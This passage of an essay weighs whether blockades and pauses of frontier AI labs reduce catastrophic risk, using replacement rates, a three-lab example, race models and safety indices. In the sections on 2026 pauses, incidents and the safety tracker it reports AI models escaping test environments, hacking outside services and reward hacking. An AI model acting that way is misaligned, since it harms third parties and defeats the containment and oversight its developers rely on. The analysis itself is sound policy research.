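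By contrast, a French court ruled on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce by burning its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). Milieudefensie claims that the judges also rejected the company's argument that such a duty would be ineffective, as reported in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*. Milieudefensie has an interest in reading the ruling that way. Even if its reading is right, the ruling would not show that the replacement rate for oil is low, because a court may impose a duty on a company for reasons of responsibility.

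### Where the comparison with AI fails

Oil producers can replace a competitor's lost output only by increasing their own. A rival AI lab can make up another lab's loss just by carrying on as before, because it was already working towards the same discovery. In this respect AI labs are easier to replace than oil companies, and a lab seven weeks behind the leader can make up the leader's loss even if the elasticity of supply is low.

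In another respect, frontier labs are harder to replace than oil companies. A barrel of oil can be burned only once, but any number of labs can use the same discovery. Halting a frontier lab may therefore deprive its rivals of ideas they would have used, whereas halting an oil company doesn't make other companies worse at drilling.

The harm from AI also builds up differently from the harm from oil. Emissions add up, so if other producers replace half of a cut in oil, half of the benefit remains. But a single careless lab may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so one successful training run at a rival lab can cancel most of the benefit of a long halt elsewhere.

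Research also has no price that rises when one lab stops. Oil producers can all learn of a shortage from the price within hours, but rival labs may not know that a competitor has paused until it announces the pause. If they already use all the chips and researchers they can get, they also have little room to respond. The elasticity formula therefore can't provide even a rough replacement rate for AI.

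The distinction between sales and production does apply to AI labs. A rival can take over a lab's customers, as other traders took over Enron's, without taking over its research. Customers moving to rivals therefore does not show that the rivals have made up the lost progress.

### Interruptions in 2026

Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that in early 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the provider of AI for the US military's classified systems. A rival made up the Pentagon's loss, but the dispute did not visibly slow Anthropic's research. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and in June Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's best model on the index. So although the switch is good evidence that customers move to rivals, it provides almost no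 evidence about how quickly rivals make up lost research.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is similarly weak evidence. It took a finished model away from users, but the developer kept the weights and everything it had learned from the training. Users also had a close substitute in GPT-5.5 Pro, which was only one point behind on the index. Both episodes resemble a limit on Shell's sales.

OpenAI's own pauses come closer to a cut in production. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed a restricted form of this work fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.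 Reinforcement learning is the phase of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

Even this pause was far from a complete stop, since smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and the company's products all continued. OpenAI later explained that it had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It released Astra six days later. Astra might have come out earlier without the pause, but OpenAI has not published the original release date, so outsiders cannot work out how much time it lost.

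The true value of d could be higher or lower than two weeks. The work that continued would lower it, and the new security rules would raise it. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and some of the burden continues after training restarts because the company now monitors its models much more closely. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A lab that pauses to fix a problem may therefore come back slower than before, unlike a lab that only waits for protesters to leave.

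The second pause was shorter but covered more. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out of its restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed reinforcement learning and its internal use of frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

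Rivals' releases during the 11-day pause in August don't show that the pause sped up their work, although the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests replacement. Developers prepare new models for months, so a model released during the pause was almost certainly close to ready when it began. To show replacement, one would need the rival's schedule from before the pause and some sign that it then brought the release forward or moved staff and chips to the project. A crowded release calendar does suggest that g is small, which is a reason to expect a high replacement rate in a long halt, even if nobody reacted to this one.

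OpenAI itself says that the September pause hurt its competitive position. Business Standard reported the claim in its coverage of the company's November essay, which came out the day Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks. OpenAI used the claim to argue for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't fall behind the rest. It therefore had a reason to stress the harm, and it gave no figure.

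The claim is plausible, but it doesn't imply that rivals made up the lost work. Suppose OpenAI was seven weeks ahead and the pause delayed it by the full 11 days. Its lead would have shrunk from 49 days to 38, but the frontier would still have arrived 11 days later, so the replacement rate would have been zero.

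## Judging who moves ahead when one lab is held back

If a halt lasts longer than a lab's lead, another company moves ahead, and the displacement objection holds that this can make the world less safe. Anthropic gave the clearest version of this argument in February 2026, when it explained why it would no longer promise to stop on its own.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

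Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that the more careful companies could then no longer carry out research on safety. In the version that took effect in July, Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is therefore a forecast by a company that profits from carrying on. There is no case to check it against, because the pauses later in 2026 were too short to provide one.

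The forecast is also incomplete, because when the leading lab stops, the lead passes to its most capable rival, whose protections may be strong or weak. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace only if they were also the next most capable. In June 2026, OpenAI was just behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's index.

Anthropic devised the displacement objection for the case of a lab that chooses to stop. Careful labs are more likely to make that choice, so voluntary pauses tend to take careful labs out of the lead. Protesters, however, can choose to blockade a careless lab. The objection is therefore stronger against voluntary pauses than against blockades in general.

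### Kaplan's and Karnofsky's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. He also said that Anthropic would probably lose its relevance as an innovator if it stopped, in a situation where its work added no risk beyond what others were already creating. The point about added risk is the replaceability objection, which Kaplan can combine with the displacement objection only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

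Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gave more detailed reasons against promising a unilateral pause years in advance, though he does not rule one out. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also expects a long period in which a lab can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone that they are dangerous, and a lab that paused then would look alarmist. Finally, he thinks a company in the lead can propose a joint halt more credibly than one that has fallen behind.

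He also complained that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the company would then have to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Williams and Freund think it is better to drop such a promise openly than to keep one that the company will not follow, although their first reaction to the change was rather negative.

Only some of this applies to a blockade. Karnofsky's worry about opportunistic rivals applies, and so does his point about the leader's credibility, if the obstruction lasts long enough for the lab to lose its lead. But a company makes no claim about danger when protesters chain its door, so nobody can accuse it of raising a false alarm. The blockade also gives it no reason to hide what its models can do.

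### "Any lab can say this"

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi worried that pointing at worse rivals would become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead however great the risk. The post quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who argued that a company which has decided its presence improves the race can never decide to leave. There is some evidence that the argument spreads easily. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

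The critics also doubt that Anthropic's care will last. Oliver Habryka, who has long criticised the company's promises, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He agrees that the old policy was unworkable, but thinks the company should still answer for breaking it. Williams and Freund reply that the commitment was always conditional, because earlier versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. But they also say Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the commitment was binding.

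This dispute matters for obstruction because the displacement objection depends on the obstructed lab being careful when dangerous capabilities arrive, which is when it will have the most to lose by being careful. A lab that relaxes its rules as rivals get closer may provide less protection than its current rules suggest.

thezvi promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period despite serious harm to itself. The company's decision in November to delay its next training run by at least six weeks may meet that test, because it could lose first place during a delay that long.

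Any lab can use this claim as an excuse, as critics charge, but it may still be true when a particular lab makes it. A small calculation shows how.

### An example with three labs

Suppose that one of three labs will be the first to build a dangerous system, and that the risk of catastrophe depends on which one it is. The total risk is then the sum, over all the labs, of each lab's chance of being first multiplied by the risk if it is first:

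total risk = p<sub>A</sub>r<sub>A</sub> + p<sub>B</sub>r<sub>B</sub> + p<sub>C</sub>r<sub>C</sub>

The numbers in this example are invented. Lab A, the most careful of three labs, has a 0.4 chance of being first and a 0.10 risk of causing a catastrophe if it is. Lab B also has a 0.4 chance of being first, but its risk is 0.20. Lab C has a 0.2 chance of being first and a risk of 0.30. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.18.

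Now suppose protesters hold back one lab long enough to reduce its chance of being first by 0.2, and the other two labs gain 0.1 each.

| Lab that protesters hold back | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

Holding back A raises the risk by a sixth, and holding back C lowers it by the same amount. The change equals the chance that shifts to the other labs, here 0.2, multiplied by the difference between their average risk and the risk of the lab held back. For A, that is 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.03.

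All three labs could publish Anthropic's paragraph about weak protections, but it would be true only of A. It cannot be true of the riskiest lab, because any lab that replaced it would be safer.

The result for B depends on A and C gaining equally. If A took the whole 0.2, the total would fall to 0.16, and if C took it, the total would rise to 0.20. Protesters who know only that B is moderately careful therefore can't tell whether blocking its door would help, because that also depends on which rival would gain.

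### How much delay would make up for it

The calculation so far leaves out any benefit from delay. Holding back A also postpones the arrival of the dangerous system, and researchers or governments may use the extra time to make all the labs safer. Every lab's risk must fall by about 14% to bring the figure from 0.21 back to 0.18, since 0.18 ÷ 0.21 is roughly 0.86.

That is a lot to expect from a few weeks. It is even more to expect if A produced much of the safety research that B and C relied on, because holding A back could then make B and C riskier. This is the other half of Anthropic's argument. The critics could answer that a halt need not stop safety research, and that A's staff might do more of it while they could not train new models.

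However, a shift of 0.2 would require a long halt. If a one-day blockade moves only 0.001 of A's chance to the other two labs, the total risk rises by 0.00015, and a fall of less than a tenth of one per cent in every lab's risk would offset it. The harm from a short blockade is tiny, but one day of delay may not achieve much either, so whether the blockade reduces risk overall depends on the ratio between them.

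That ratio probably gets worse as the halt gets longer. The frontier delay normally stops growing once the halt outlasts the lab's lead, but the lab keeps falling further behind and becomes less likely to be first. Much of the harm from halting a careful lab therefore comes after most of the benefit.

The example counts only the lab that gets there first, although a careless lab that arrives a month later might still cause a catastrophe. It also keeps each lab's risk fixed when the lead changes, even though a lab might take more risks if its rivals were closer.

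### What independent gradings can show

In practice, nobody knows how risky each lab is. Even Anthropic admits in its policy that it will often lack the information to compare its competitors' models and safeguards with its own. Outsiders know less, but several organisations have tried to compare the companies.

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank. Seven experts used public material and companies' survey answers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

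On these scores, OpenAI resembles lab B. If it lost ground equally to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it would lose it to companies whose scores average about 2.34, almost the same as its own. If Anthropic gained most, the lead would pass to a company with a higher score. The same blockade at Anthropic would favour companies whose scores average about 2.15, well below Anthropic's 2.66. If the scores reflect relative risk, the displacement objection is therefore much weaker against Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI than it would be against blockades of Anthropic.

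There are good reasons to doubt that grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index show which companies take the most care to prevent catastrophe. The grades combine technical testing with governance, transparency and other matters, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy. The institute wants the index to put pressure on companies' reputations, which gives them a reason to improve whatever reviewers can see. No company scored above C− in existential safety, the category closest to the risk of catastrophe. Even if the reviewers ranked the leading companies correctly, they may have found little difference in how much care those companies take to prevent catastrophe.

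Two of the panel's reviewers have also been involved in the dispute over blockades. Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn, and David Krueger supported her. Reviewers who think all the labs are reckless may still rank them fairly, but their grades are based on judgement, not measured accident rates.

The same three companies lead the ranking as in the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered in December, but the order below them has changed. Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Protesters who chose a target by its place in the middle of the ranking could find the order reversed within a year.

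Another project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, grades how much companies disclose about their models. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the index's 2025 edition gave IBM 95 points out of 100 and xAI 14, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle. Disclosure helps outsiders check a company's claims, but how much a company discloses doesn't establish how careful it is. The index is therefore little help in deciding which of the leading labs protesters should prefer to see in front.

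Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker launched by the safety company Gray Swan that compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

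The ranking changes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model processes. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted these attacks best, with Anthropic's models close behind. Google's rank therefore depends on the behaviour and the model tested. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on reward hacking but worse in the overall index. The tracker covers only how released models behave, so it cannot show whether a company would hold back a dangerous model or how it protects its unreleased models.

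Anthropic and OpenAI do better than xAI on the index and on reward hacking, so a blockade that moved the lead from either of them to xAI would probably raise the risk. It is unclear from the gradings whether Anthropic or OpenAI is safer.

This uncertainty weakens the displacement objection without removing it. If an observer in the three-lab example is 75% sure that A's risk is 0.10 and C's is 0.30, and sees a 25% chance of the reverse, holding back A raises the expected risk from 0.19 to 0.205. Delay then has to reduce risk by about 7% to break even, instead of 14%. If the observer has no idea which lab is safer, changing the leader causes no expected harm, and even a small benefit from delay is enough to lower the expected risk.

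The size of the gaps between the labs' risks matters as well as their order. Suppose the risks are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. A is still the safest, but holding it back raises the total only from 0.196 to 0.202, and a 3% fall in risk would offset that. We can't distinguish this case from the original one by ranking alone. For the displacement objection to be persuasive, a critic has to show that the obstructed lab is much safer than its nearest rivals, and no public grading measures that.

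### What the incidents of 2026 can show

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached external systems during tests. The *AI Safety Index* leaves out the summer's incidents because its reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June. OpenAI's score of 2.28 therefore does not reflect its models' attack on Hugging Face in July.

An incident shows how a lab's safeguards worked against a capable model, which a published policy cannot show. But counting incidents is a poor way to compare labs. Suppose one lab runs 1,000 risky tests and has ten escapes, while another runs 100 and has five. The second lab has fewer incidents, but its tests lead to escapes five times as often. Outsiders rarely know how many tests a lab has run.

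They also know only about the escapes that somebody noticed and made public, so a lab that monitors its models well and discloses escapes may look worse than one that does neither. And a model has to be good at hacking before it can break into anything, so a clean record may just mean that a company's models are less capable. If that company later took the lead, its safeguards might not yet have been tested against models that hack well.

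How a company responds may be more revealing, because stopping work is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after the incidents. But Fortune reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had meanwhile signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. If they were right, the pauses are evidence of staff pressure as much as of the companies' own caution, and a rival whose staff applied similar pressure might have paused too.

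The incidents do suggest that several leading labs share a weakness in containing their models. A shared weakness makes the choice between labs matter less in relative terms. If each of the three labs in the example were riskier by 0.10, the total risk would be 0.28, and holding back A would raise it to 0.31. Every lab's risk would then have to fall by about 10%, instead of 14%, to make up for the change of leader. The world would be more dangerous whichever lab was ahead, and extra time to fix the shared weakness would be worth more.

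## How rivals' caution changes when the lead narrows

The three-lab example kept each lab's risk fixed, but a lab may take less care when a rival gets closer, even if the rival never overtakes it. A blockade that slows the leader and narrows the gap could therefore make the leader more dangerous. Most of the evidence for this comes from mathematical models. In the best-known model, slowing the leader and removing a competitor can have opposite effects on risk.

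### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu). Every value in that range is equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
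3. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, between 0 and 1, is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

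If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little, but if µ is small, almost any team can win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the others.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know about each other.

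### A smaller lead makes the leader less safe

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

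s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest level possible without tempting the second team to overtake. If its lead, Δ, is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 0.2. If the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader keeps its safety at 0.8, the second team can win with a safety of almost 0.7, which is worth much more to it than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster to 0.8.

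We can represent a blockade as a cut in one team's capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs A, B and C have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and that e is 0.5.

| What protesters do | Leader | Lead | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cut A's capability by 0.3 | A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Close A for good | B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
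| Cut B's capability by 0.2 | A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Cut C's capability by 0.2 | A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Slowing A is harmful even though A stays in front. This doesn't depend on A being more conscientious than B, because all the teams in the model have the same values and A is careful only because its lead allows it to be. Unlike the displacement objection, this objection therefore doesn't require a critic to know which lab is safer.

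Slowing B, on the other hand, makes the race safer because it lets A be more careful. In the earlier arithmetic, blockading the second lab achieved nothing because it didn't delay the frontier. Here it is the protesters' best option.

The harm from slowing the leader is also limited, because the leader can lose only as much safety as it has. In the model, a leader that is 0.02 ahead has a safety of 0.04, so erasing its lead raises the risk only from 0.96 to 1. If frontier labs are only weeks apart, a blockade may do little extra harm in this way, but in the model the leader would then already be taking almost no care.

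The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 don't fit the model, because both companies stopped some training with rivals close behind. Perhaps the labs have reasons for caution that the model leaves out, or perhaps a few weeks is a larger lead on the model's scale than it seems. Nobody knows how to convert weeks into units of c. The level of enmity, e, is just as uncertain. If e were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety, and cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 would not reduce safety.

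### Removing a competitor can make the race safer

Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

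s = µ/(en),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, five teams choose a safety of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 0.6. Four teams choose 0.5, and the risk falls to 0.5. With fewer rivals, each team is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from an unsafe AI.

In this version, slowing one team without anyone knowing would not change the risk, because the teams' choices depend only on µ, e and n. Closing a team for good would lower the risk if the other teams knew about it.

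The comparison between five teams and four also holds on average when capabilities are public. With the same values of µ and e, the formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive for that case gives a risk of 0.67 for five teams and 0.61 for four. Since the capabilities are random, this describes closing one of the five labs at random. Protesters would normally know roughly which lab they were closing, so it helps to separate the cases:

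- Closing a lab in third place or lower changes nothing, because the gap between the top two stays the same.
- Closing the leader leaves the average risk at 0.67, because the gap between second and third place is typically just as large as the gap between first and second.
- Closing the lab in second place lowers the average risk to about 0.38, because the leader is then much further ahead.

All of the improvement therefore comes from closing the second-place lab. The general rule that fewer competitors make a race safer is little help to protesters who want to close the leader. In the example with labs A, B and C, closing A tripled the risk.

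If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. As an exception to the rule, adding teams can therefore make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

A lab that closes also leaves chips and researchers behind. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed and the risk rises. This supports the case for fewer competitors. But if the remaining firms take over the closed lab's resources, each has more than before, which always brings AGI sooner in the model. Whether it also makes AGI more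 dangerous depends on the number of firms. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, and the effect of extra resources on the risk reverses.

### What the 2013 model leaves out

These results depend mainly on the assumption, also made in the three-lab example, that only the winner's safety matters. In the model, blocking a careless lab that would finish later therefore achieves nothing unless that lab is close enough to pressure the leader. In reality, blocking it might prevent a catastrophe.

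Extra time has no value of its own in the model either, so if protesters delayed every team by ten years, the risk of disaster would stay the same. The model can therefore show how slowing a leader might do harm, but not whether that harm outweighs the benefit of delaying the frontier.

The race is also unrealistic in that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the difference. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, relaxes this assumption so that a better score only improves a team's chance of winning. Teams then gain less by skimping on safety, and the race is usually safer. But when two teams know each other's capabilities, the race is still most dangerous if they are equally capable, so narrowing the lead remains a concern.

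Emery and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. This makes the race more dangerous because teams that are behind tend to cut more corners, and because each team can rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

### When extra time makes AI safer

A more recent paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three identical labs during a period in which AI takes over more and more of AI research. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Knowledge about safety builds up over time, so a lab that develops more slowly knows more by the time its models become dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

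Gan chooses the numbers so that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured them. Gan then fixes one lab at a lower share, lets the other two respond, and compares the result with a rule that holds all three to the same share.

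| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if only one lab is restrained | Risk if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Holding back one lab lowers the risk in every case, but only by 27% to 30% as much as the common rule would. Most of the reduction comes from the restrained lab itself. Each lab produces a third of the danger when all three move at the same speed, so if one almost stopped and its rivals carried on at 50%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 61%. The rivals also slow down, which lowers it further, to 57%.

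When one lab is nearly out of the running, the other two slow down because each has a better chance of winning the prize, and so more to lose from a catastrophe. But the contest between them is also closer to even, which makes a month's head start more valuable. Gan finds that rivals slow down in response to a small restraint if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is smaller. The values in the table lie exactly on the boundary, so a very small restraint, such as a blockade lasting a few days, would barely affect the rivals.

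Gan's model leaves out the behaviour that made a narrow lead dangerous in the 2013 model, so its result doesn't refute the earlier one. Every lab in Gan's model spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety, so rivals can go faster but can't cut their safety share. The labs also start even and set their speeds only once, so protesters are never holding back a known leader. Because the labs are identical, a less careful one can't take over.

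The two models therefore reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different sources of danger. If the danger comes from every lab and falls as safety knowledge grows, slowing one lab reduces risk somewhat. If it comes only from the winner, and the winner's caution depends on its lead, slowing the leader increases risk. Real labs probably pose both kinds of danger, and no published model gives a reliable way to weigh them.

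### When rivals can respond by slowing down

A narrow lead need not make competitors reckless if they can watch each other and slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below it. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk can grow as that firm moves further past the threshold.

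If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing unconditionally is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint is. The leader can then stop until the other firm catches up, and the two can continue together as fast as safety improves. Two level firms can be perfectly safe in this model, whereas a tie was the most dangerous situation in the 2013 model. But if safety is too far behind at the start, the leader prefers to keep racing.

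At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or show restraint, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down against a rival that always races. The leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead and earns about 1.5% less profit than if it had raced from the start, so it would not choose to slow down. Protesters might force it to, but they would gain only that short period of safety, because the race would resume once the firms were level. If the rival were willing to show restraint, the same slowdown could make both firms safe permanently.

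*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. Economic theory normally predicts that firms delay risky investments when a mistake would be very costly, but the paper argues that this doesn't apply to AGI, because a catastrophe would hurt every competitor. The catastrophe therefore doesn't affect how each competitor compares going first with going second, and the fear that a rival will get there first dominates.

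In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger does affect the firms' choices, because a leader that slows down lowers the risk it faces. But a leading lab that thinks its rivals would cause the catastrophe anyway has little reason to be careful, however great the danger. Accepting the replaceability objection may therefore lead a lab to race harder. A conditional promise to stop is one way to change what rivals expect.

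### What volunteers did in an experimental race

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. The most relevant experiment grew out of a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In this model, unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback. If they move 1.5 times as fast and a large prize is within reach, all developers would be better off developing safely when the risk of a setback is above 33%, but unsafe development still spreads until the risk reaches about 78%.

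Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this race into an online game. They paired volunteers from the recruitment site Prolific and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2.

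A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing everything earned in the game, depending on the version. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. If both players always chose Safe, each could expect about 59 points. A player who always chose Unsafe against a rival who always chose Safe would win about 122 points, but in the 90% version would keep them only one time in ten, for an average of about 12.

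Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average player chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Since always choosing Unsafe was a bad bet at 90%, some players may not have worked out what the risk meant for their earnings.

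The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if a rival had chosen it in the previous round. This finding is exploratory, and it was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

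The evidence that players took more risks when they were behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The pattern appeared when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but it was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first-round choice. By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

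Even a clear result would be weak evidence about frontier labs. The setback in the game cost the winner a few pounds at most and left the rival's earnings untouched, while a lab that skimps on safety could endanger billions of people who have no part in the race. A lab might be less careful than the volunteers because other people would bear most of the harm, or more careful because many people are more reluctant to endanger others than to gamble with their own money. The experiment can't show which is more likely.

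The volunteers also played alone, with two minutes for each decision, and could see exactly how far ahead their rival was. A lab has to answer to a board, employees and regulators, and often doesn't know what its rivals have built. No one outside the game interfered with the players' progress. Researchers could test the effect of obstruction more directly by setting some leaders back at random partway through the game and seeing whether they, or their rivals, then chose Unsafe more often.

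## Whether foreign developers would fill the gap

If a halt covered every frontier lab in the United States, the nearest rivals would be in China. People who object that "China will do it anyway" assume that Chinese developers are close behind, that they could keep going without American models and chips, and that their government would let them. Any of these could be true without the others.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

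Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, but a Chinese company may have better models that it hasn't published.

The lag depends on the task. Open-weight models have trailed by four months on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags on narrower tests of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly (about seven months) and cyber capabilities (six to seven months). The best open-weight model for cyber capabilities in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

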